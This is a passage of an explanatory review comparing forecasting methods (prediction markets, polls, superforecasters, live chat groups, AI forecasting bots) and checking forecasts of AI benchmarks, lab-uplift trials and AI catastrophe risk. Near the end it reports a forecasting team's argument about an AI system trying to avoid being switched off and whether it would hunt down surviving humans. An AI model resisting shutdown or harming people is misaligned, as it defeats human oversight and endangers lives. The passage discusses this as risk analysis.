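A trader's order depends not only on their beliefs but also on how much money they have, what they already own and how much risk they want to take. This may explain why people revealed information in a survey that they didn't reveal by trading a moment later. In 16% of orders, traders accepted a price that looked like a bad deal given their own stated belief, as when someone buys at 65 cents after putting the probability at 45%. This was about twice as common when traders were closing a position as when they were opening one, perhaps because some wanted to lock in a profit.

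These traders could see the market price and the order book when they stated their beliefs, so their answers probably reflected some of what the others knew. We can't conclude that a survey run without a market would have scored 0.210. The 2017 experiment is better evidence of how such a survey performs, because its poll participants were not trading.

The belief aggregate was more accurate in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 for the price. In the second half, the price was slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Prices also did worse when there was a wide gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. In the study's fitted model, with no such gap, prices lead by 0.042 when a question resolves, and this lead shrinks by 0.014 for each month before that. The two methods would then be level about three months before resolution.

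### Better forecasters or a better method?

The randomised comparison of two types of market by Atanasov and colleagues was part of a larger study that also asked whether it matters more who forecasts or how. In the tournament's fourth season, they compared superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, with over three times as many ordinary participants. Both groups included people in team polls and people in a market with an automated market maker. These are the average scores on 136 questions:

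| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with an automated market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045. Replacing a market with a team poll that used the full formula improved it by about 0.015, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). A simple mean of the superforecasters' answers beat the best formula applied to the larger crowd. Even two teams of superforecasters (24 to 28 people in total) averaged 0.176 without weighting.

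This partly answers the Metaculus commenter who wondered whether to hire a few very good forecasters or collect forecasts from hundreds of strangers. The small group is much more accurate. But the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters by scoring thousands of people on hundreds of questions over several years, and an organisation that can't hire people with a similar forecasting record would have to pay for that search.

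The market may have tied with the poll, unlike in the 2017 result, because it used an automated market maker instead of an order book. The automated market maker's lead of 0.034 over the order book, reported earlier, is more than enough to account for the change. The small remaining gap among superforecasters may be mostly due to market prices that were not extreme enough. When the researchers extremized the superforecasters' market prices with a setting taken from earlier data, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156.

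The comparison is weaker because superforecasters were not randomly assigned to markets or polls. Of the 107 who were already superforecasters in the third season, 85 chose polls. Superforecasters also had at least a season's practice, and the organisers invited them to workshops, so their 0.045 advantage may partly reflect training and motivation as well as talent. Both groups were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters' advantage came from distinguishing more sharply, in the probabilities they gave, between events that happened and events that didn't.

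Polls and markets were both useful for identifying good forecasters. People's rankings were more stable from one season to the next in polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in markets (0.20), where one lucky bet can make a trader look skilled. But people who became superforecasters through the market later forecast about as well in polls as those who had qualified through polls.

The three studies suggest that an organisation should put finding good forecasters ahead of choosing between a market and a poll. The 2017 study is consistent with this, because much of what its formula does is favour people with good records. Dana and colleagues' results also suggest that anyone already running a market should ask traders what they believe, since this takes little effort and improves on the market price.

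### Trials of live groups

There is much less evidence for live group forecasting. The trials below all come from Unanimous AI and used the text-chat version of Thinkscape, its linked-room system.

| Task | Participants | Live group | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jar of gumballs | 241 | 12% error | 25% error for the survey mean |
| Fantasy football, 11 weeks | 25 to 30 a week | 86.8 points | 74.2 for the most popular picks |
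| Baseball, 59 games | 20 to 25 a session | About 58% correct | About 55% expected from betting odds |
| Basketball, 50 games | 25 to 30 a session | 62% correct | 50% expected from betting lines |

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar and asked how many gumballs it held, with ten possible answers. After four minutes of discussion, the group's estimate was off by 82 gumballs. The mean of the same people's survey answers was off by 163, and the average individual was off by 361.

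The experiment used only one jar. If people tend to guess too low and the discussion happened to raise the estimate, the group would do well on this jar but badly on one that people overestimate. The paper's statistical test compares the group with the average individual, so it gives little evidence about whether discussion is more accurate than averaging people's guesses. The same people also did both tasks, so practice may have helped them with the second task.

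*Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) tested live groups on fantasy football. Each week, groups of fans spent a fixed budget on five players and scored points based on how those players performed in real games. The live groups averaged 86.8 points over 11 weeks, compared with 77.2 for the median individual and 74.2 for a team of the most popular choices in each position.

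That last comparator is weak because it scored below the median individual. Picking each position separately also ignores the budget, and in two weeks the researchers had to replace popular players because the team cost too much. The live group could discuss whether an expensive quarterback justified a cheaper receiver. Participants always filled in the survey first, so the live group was considering the same choices for a second time. About a third of the individual teams still outscored the live group.

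*Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups in the baseball trial were right on 78% of their "high confidence" picks, while the betting odds implied 57%. These were the 27 games in which the group expected its chosen team to win by at least 1.5 runs. On the other 32 games, the groups were right only 41% of the time, while the odds implied 53%.

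Over all 59 games, the groups made about 34 correct picks, compared with about 32 implied by the betting odds. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the low-confidence picks are useful too, because a gambler could bet against them. But the groups may have had good luck on one set of games and bad luck on the other. Splitting the games again by how much people talked gives more extreme figures, such as 88% correct on high-confidence picks with lively discussion, but that figure is based on just 16 games.

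In the basketball trial, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked groups of fans to predict games "against the spread" (*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, 2026). The spread is a handicap in points that a bookmaker sets so that each side has a roughly even chance of winning the bet. The groups forecast 56 games. The researchers set aside six as toss-ups, and the groups got 31 of the remaining 50 right.

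With 50 games, sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy between just under 50% and about 75%. The paper gives a $p$-value of 0.059, which is the chance that someone tossing a coin would get 31 or more right. Including the chance of doing equally badly doubles it to about 0.12. If the groups' true accuracy is 62%, the researchers would need roughly 135 games to have an 80% chance of showing that it differs from 50% at the usual 5% level.

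Leaving out the 12 games with the least conversation raises the accuracy to 68%, which Rosenberg and colleagues report beat the prediction market Polymarket ($p = 0.062$). Unanimous AI headlined its own announcement, *New Study*, with the claim that teams using Thinkscape "outperform prediction markets". The data don't support such a general claim. Researchers can divide 50 games in many ways, and some divisions will look impressive by chance.

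Unanimous AI has published other encouraging results. The fantasy football paper cites earlier studies of its swarm interface, in which financial traders improved their accuracy by 36% compared with combined survey answers, and doctors made 33% fewer diagnostic errors than with traditional methods. Researchers at MIT and Stanford worked with the company on these studies. Schumann and colleagues also cite a study in which groups of 35 people scored an IQ of 128 together, while combining their separate answers gave 115. Unanimous AI's *Group of 42 Sports Fans using Thinkscape Score in 89th Percentile* describes one entry in a 2024 basketball contest, which, like the estimate of one jar, is only a single trial.

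The gumball paper has three authors, all of whom work for Unanimous AI. Each of the other main papers has four, three of whom work there. The company benefits from favourable comparisons, and these papers contain several, though that doesn't make their results wrong. A replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be more useful than another trial with a different sport.

A replication could also compare live discussion with a stronger method. In the basketball trial, every participant made a personal prediction before each discussion, and 43 people forecast at least 12 games. Researchers could weight those predictions by past accuracy, as in the Good Judgment Project, and check whether discussion improves on the result. They could also compare discussion with the tournament's team polls, in which members shared arguments but kept separate forecasts that the formula could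 weight.

The groups in the sports trials picked winners, and a language model judged from the chat how strongly each person supported each option. Nobody stated a probability, so the headline accuracy figures don't measure calibration. A regulator would need that measure, because a group can be very good at picking the likelier team and still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

### AI forecasters in the crowd

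Language models can already produce forecasts cheaply, and Metaculus has tested them against its professional forecasters in a series of tournaments. In the January to April 2026 tournament, ten professionals and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The organisers picked the bots by their results on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' answers.

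The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.87-point lead for them to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. A 1.25-point gap means the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, on average. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 18% less probability. The bots came close to the professionals within a year, although 99 questions are too few to show that the two teams are equally good.

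Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked them all together. Their advantages included having three days for each question, compared with an hour and a half for the bots, and being able to read one another's forecasts and comments. Most of the leading bots whose makers answered a survey used OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series, so the results provide little evidence about systems released since.

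Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters deserve more suspicion. Most of them come from tests on questions that had already resolved (Metaculus, 2026), so a system may have found the answer while searching the web or seen it in training. ForecastBench uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on it and the best language model 0.101 (on the modern Brier scale). The benchmark's organisers estimated from past progress that the two would be level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

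There is less evidence on how AI compares with market prices. The review describes a live test in which AIA Forecaster came close to the market consensus on 64 questions, which its developers said were too few to show a difference between the two.

Bots can improve a crowd's forecasts even if they are less accurate than the people in it. If an analyst had averaged the probabilities of the two Metaculus teams, the average would have trailed the professionals by no more than about 0.6 points per question, because under logarithmic scoring the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint between their separate scores. Disagreement between the teams would have improved its score further. For example, if the professionals' forecast is 80% and the bots' is 60%, averaging gains 1 point over the midpoint if the event happens and 6 points if it doesn't. Disagreements of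 that size on most questions would have put the average ahead of the professionals.

This is a calculation of what mixing could do, and Metaculus scored its two teams separately. The AIA Forecaster report has more direct evidence. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. People can also use AI before they answer. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%.

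Adding more bots to a team soon stops improving its forecasts. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points. Teams larger than ten did worse because each added bot was weaker than the last. Bots that use the same few models and news services probably make many of the same mistakes. If human forecasters all start to consult those models, their errors will become more alike too.

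### What AI risk questions lack

We can't tell from the IARPA tournament data how polls or markets would perform over decades, as forecasts for 2050 or 2100 would require. Across the tournament's four seasons, the median question was open for 82 days. Polls did best relative to order-book markets when the answer was furthest away, but that was only several months. Extending Dana and colleagues' fitted line to ten years gives an absurd result, with market prices about 1.6 points behind polls on a scale that only goes up to 2.

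The tests also had answers that almost everyone would accept, such as the final score of a basketball game or the number of gumballs in a jar. Metaculus still had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions (9%) in its spring bot tournament, although they were about events only months away. A question about whether AI has caused a catastrophe, or whether people have lost control of a system, would be much harder to settle.

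The successful formulas needed many similar questions with known answers, which the researchers used to find out who was accurate and how far to extremize. Without those two steps, Dana and colleagues' belief aggregate would have scored 0.249, worse than the market's score. An analyst working on AI catastrophe would have to take both the forecasters' track records and the amount of extremizing from other subjects.

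Even a hundred comparable questions about rare events would provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. If each of 100 independent disasters had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none happened. If none did, a group that had said 0.1% every time would look better than one that had correctly said 1%. Questions about AI evaluations are much closer to the tournament's conditions, because benchmark results usually arrive within a few years and forecasters can predict dozens of them.

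## Forecasts of AI evaluation results against what happened

Some forecasts of AI evaluation results can now be checked against the results. XPT participants forecast several benchmark scores in 2022, and LEAP participants have answered similar questions since 2025. The website AI Digest invited readers to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI later reviewed the accuracy of their forecasts. Another group forecast the result of a trial in which the non-profit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work.

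| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | Yes | Too low |
| The same | XPT experts | 8.6% | Yes | Too low |
| RE-Bench score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
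| Cybench score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OpenAI raises its weapons risk level to "High" in 2025 | AI Digest | 30% | Yes | Too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem, 2025 | AI Digest | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
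| Novices with language models who finish three laboratory tasks | Active Site forecasters | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Still open |

For yes-or-no questions, "too low" means only that the event happened after the group gave it a probability below 50%. One such event can't show that a forecast of, say, 30% was wrong.

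### The mathematics olympiad and other XPT questions

By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved. AI systems did better on four tests than most participants had expected. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result AI systems achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for the MMLU exam, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

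On the olympiad question, both groups have very poor and fairly similar Brier scores. Superforecasters score 0.95 and experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, at 3.77 for superforecasters and 2.45 for experts. The gap of 1.32 is the natural logarithm of about 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' odds were about 42 to 1 against a gold medal, and the experts' were about 11 to 1.

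The benchmark questions need a different measure of accuracy because participants forecast a score, not a yes or no. The percentages above are presumably the probability that participants gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. Over many questions, an ideal forecaster's values on this measure would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50%. If the four outcomes were unrelated, an ideal forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about four times in a hundred. But the outcomes were clearly related, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four results. The record is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

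The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which helps accuracy when progress is fast, rather than from knowledge of AI. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected \$4.50, and the actual cost was \$7.50. Over all 38 questions, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group in the tournament from the least accurate.

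The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, but it didn't beat a rule that extends the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This gives simple rules an advantage they wouldn't have on a question like the olympiad, where there was hardly any trend to extend.

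### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 people through its newsletter and posts on X, so the group was self-selected. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

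Their median forecasts for the five benchmarks were good overall. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). They were 20 points too low on Cybench, almost 13 points too low on OSWorld (everyday computer tasks), and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software).

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people forecast before this announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI reports that the early group's median was around 30% below the final result and the later group's was around 10% above it. Combining the two groups cancelled most of the error. If more people had answered early, the combined forecast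 could have been much too low.

The benchmarks and how they were measured also changed. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first reported the final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, forecasters saw a starting score measured by OpenAI, but Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome. On those tests, o3 scored no more than about 19%.

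Respondents' written explanations suggest why their Cybench forecasts were wrong. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. A forecast of a published score is partly a forecast of what companies will choose to publish, and respondents got that part wrong. Some also set aside the existing trend because the benchmark seemed hard.

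Some respondents added an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is close to the ideal of 80%, but everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the average considerably. For company revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

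People who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.39$).

### The 2026 survey and the markets that match it

The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions are about the end of the year, so nobody can score it yet.

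Manifold has opened markets on the same questions. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders bet on an index that combines many benchmarks. At one point during the year, their prices implied a median of about 172. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model a score of 167 in September. Prices in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied that the length of software task AI systems can complete would double about every 3.9 months. In *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, traders gave a probability of about 86% that more Americans would see AI as harmful on balance than as beneficial.

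These markets could eventually allow a comparison of how accurate polls and markets are on the same AI questions at the same date, which no published study appears to have made. The date matters because the survey's answers stopped changing in January, while traders can react to news until December. In one copy of Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, traders gave an 86% chance that a system would score at least 80% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, and in a later copy they gave 99%. Comparing the later price with the survey would mostly measure how much news had arrived in between. A fair test would use the market prices of 25 January, assuming enough people had traded by then.

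The comparison will also depend on the judgement of one person, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. He makes the final decisions on how the matched METR market resolves. He was also in charge of resolving the 2025 survey, so he kept his own forecasts off that year's public leaderboard. Three of his colleagues appeared on it, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413.

An older exercise, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), comes closest to a matched comparison. It compared forecasts for MATH and MMLU from several sources. Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind in 2021. In the first round, Hypermind's forecasters predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for mid-2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. A year later, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus community and himself first, followed by XPT's AI experts, XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

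In 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%. The eventual result was far outside Hypermind's range. XPT's superforecasters made a similar mistake on MATH. In their first-round forecasts for 2024, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, but a system had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

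This ranking is weak evidence about the methods. It covers two benchmarks, and the groups had different members, answered on different dates and used different forms. One participant recalled that Hypermind's interface had limited how wide a forecast could be, which would make a missed forecast look worse. Steinhardt was also ranking his own forecasts. XPT participants forecast results for 2024 but not 2023, so he had to judge them partly by Metaculus forecasts of later results.

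One participant in both Hypermind and XPT had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and declined to forecast that question. A few people will often already know the answer to a benchmark question, as they do with company news.

### LEAP's first answers

LEAP's panelists underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

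GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the set, and the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so their error of about three problems was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models before GPT-5.2 had solved only one problem each, though together they had solved three different ones. The question also resolves on the best score that any system gets, and new problem sets appear regularly, so an unusually easy set can raise the final answer but a hard one can't lower it. Forecasters who consider only a typical result will tend to forecast too low on questions like this.

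The median also hid a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes four times out of five. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

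The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, roughly the average pace since 2019. The actual value doubled in less than three weeks, although this partly reflects when METR published. The question stays open until December, and the answer will be at least 3.1 hours because the record can't fall. The final answer may depend on what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, though that warning applies to the more common 50% horizon, the length of tasks that a system completes half the time.

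Another LEAP question, from February 2026, was about AI systems overtaking the best human forecasters on ForecastBench. The institute's summary said that panelists expected this within the next few years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full results were very different from the summary, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, only about four months before the organisers' extrapolated date for parity.

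### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured what people can do with an AI system's help, rather than what the system can do alone, as benchmarks do. Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a series of tasks. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

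The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these numbers. The median forecast was 27% with language models and 12% without. Superforecasters were closest, with 16% and 8%, virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%, and biosecurity experts were in between. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups came out in the same order more than three-quarters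 of the time.

Virologists may have underestimated how hard the techniques are because they know them better than anyone else in the survey, and it is easy to forget how hard something was to learn. The trial's designers made a similar mistake when they planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, which were even further from the results than the median forecasts.

The low success rates also made the trial less informative than planned. Only four of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. This rules out the 27% forecast and suggests the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The 12% forecast for people without language models is consistent with the results.

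In relative terms, the forecasters expected language models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's main result doesn't rule this out, because the 95% confidence interval for the actual ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues looked for smaller benefits by combining all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with language models completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The language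 models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least \$1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

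These changes are small for people who had overestimated the success rate fivefold, but there is a reasonable case for small changes, because finishing three tasks in a well-stocked laboratory is only a small part of causing an outbreak. The forecasters were also willing to raise their estimates. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they raised the median to 0.7%. The estimates were less spread out in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so it's hard to know which of these narrowed the spread.

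The forecasters predicted that 7% of people with language models would succeed in an actual repeat in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. In a group of 77, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, so a result of 4% or 10% would be compatible with a true rate of 7%. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models yet, so the only evidence of this kind comes from models that are now more than a year old.

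### What a "High" rating resolves

AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "Medium" to "High" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much language models can help non-experts. The Active Site forecasters seem to have overestimated this for models from the same year.

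Differences between the questions explain most of the contradiction. Under the OpenAI rules that the survey used, a model reached "High" if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known one. The question resolves when OpenAI decides on a rating, even if nobody has observed a person receiving that help. When the company first applied the level to biology, with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

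Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model gives dangerous help to beginners. Safeguards cost 1 unit, and leaving them out would cost 50 units if the model is dangerous. The expected cost of leaving them out is 10 units, so the company should rate the model "High", as it should for any probability above 2%. A forecaster who understands this should be nearly certain of a "High" rating, even if they think the model is probably harmless. Someone who put the chance of a "High" rating at 30% may have judged the technology sensibly but misunderstood how companies make decisions.

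The trial can't show that the rating was wrong, either. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The rating is also meant to cover determined groups with some training, who might get much more out of the same models.

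Another reason OpenAI's ratings are awkward to forecast is that the company can change the categories. The survey asked whether the risk level for persuasion would rise to "High", and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question could not be resolved. On the two remaining questions, about cybersecurity and model autonomy, respondents gave 60% and 65% to increases that did happen. The average Brier score over the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

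### Benchmarks, revenue and other effects

This record may suggest that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's effects in the world. The laboratory trial fits this pattern, and so does public concern. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Revenue is an exception, because respondents underestimated this real-world effect of AI despite having unusually high expectations of the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annual revenue rate of \$30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly double the median forecast. Respondents had started from an outdated figure, but that explains only a small part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about \$6.4 billion would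 have given only \$19.2 billion.

Perhaps the better distinction is between outcomes that AI companies pursue directly, such as test scores and sales, and those that depend on what other people manage to do or choose to worry about. That would explain why forecasts were too low for revenue but too high for how well novices would do in a laboratory. But this explanation was made up afterwards to fit three results, and the next few could easily contradict it. Epoch AI suggests instead that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

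Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, separately predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that this was already somewhat faster than the long-term trend, but by early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low. In August, she scored ten forecasts about specific tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

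AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, including on the hardest problem, which Cotra had given an 80% chance. She had also given an 80% chance that a system could organise a child's birthday party, and it was unclear in August whether any had. Organising a wedding, which she had given a 20% chance, was still a long way off. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Benchmarks have the same bias, so a forecaster can be too cautious about them without being too cautious about AI in general.

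Forecast errors also depend on who makes the forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, also overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Applying the same upward correction to every forecast of AI progress would therefore make the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate and the AI 2027 team's less accurate.

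## Risk estimates that cannot be checked in time

Besides benchmark scores, XPT's organisers asked about disasters up to 2100, and wanted to know whether people who disagreed about them could persuade one another. From June to October 2022, the 169 participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams. Each team summarised its members' main arguments, and participants could win prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy.

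The AI questions had two thresholds. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, while extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
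| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' Brier score will be $0.0038^2$, or about 0.00001, and the experts' will be $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, both nearly perfect. The superforecasters would score better, but they probably would even if the experts were right, because a 3% risk usually doesn't materialise. Someone who trusted the two groups equally at the start should then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. Bringing the odds to 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent questions like this one, all without an extinction.

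Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra \$10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. The one exception was a question about allocating \$50 billion in a world with no existing spending. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave slightly different priorities for that money and put nuclear weapons first.

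### What the two sides argued

People with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 belong to tribes with no outside contact, which is twice the extinction threshold. They argued that an AI system trying to avoid being switched off would gain nothing by hunting down villagers who can't threaten it. They also expected people to fight back, and governments to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Some added that confident predictions of human-level AI had failed before.

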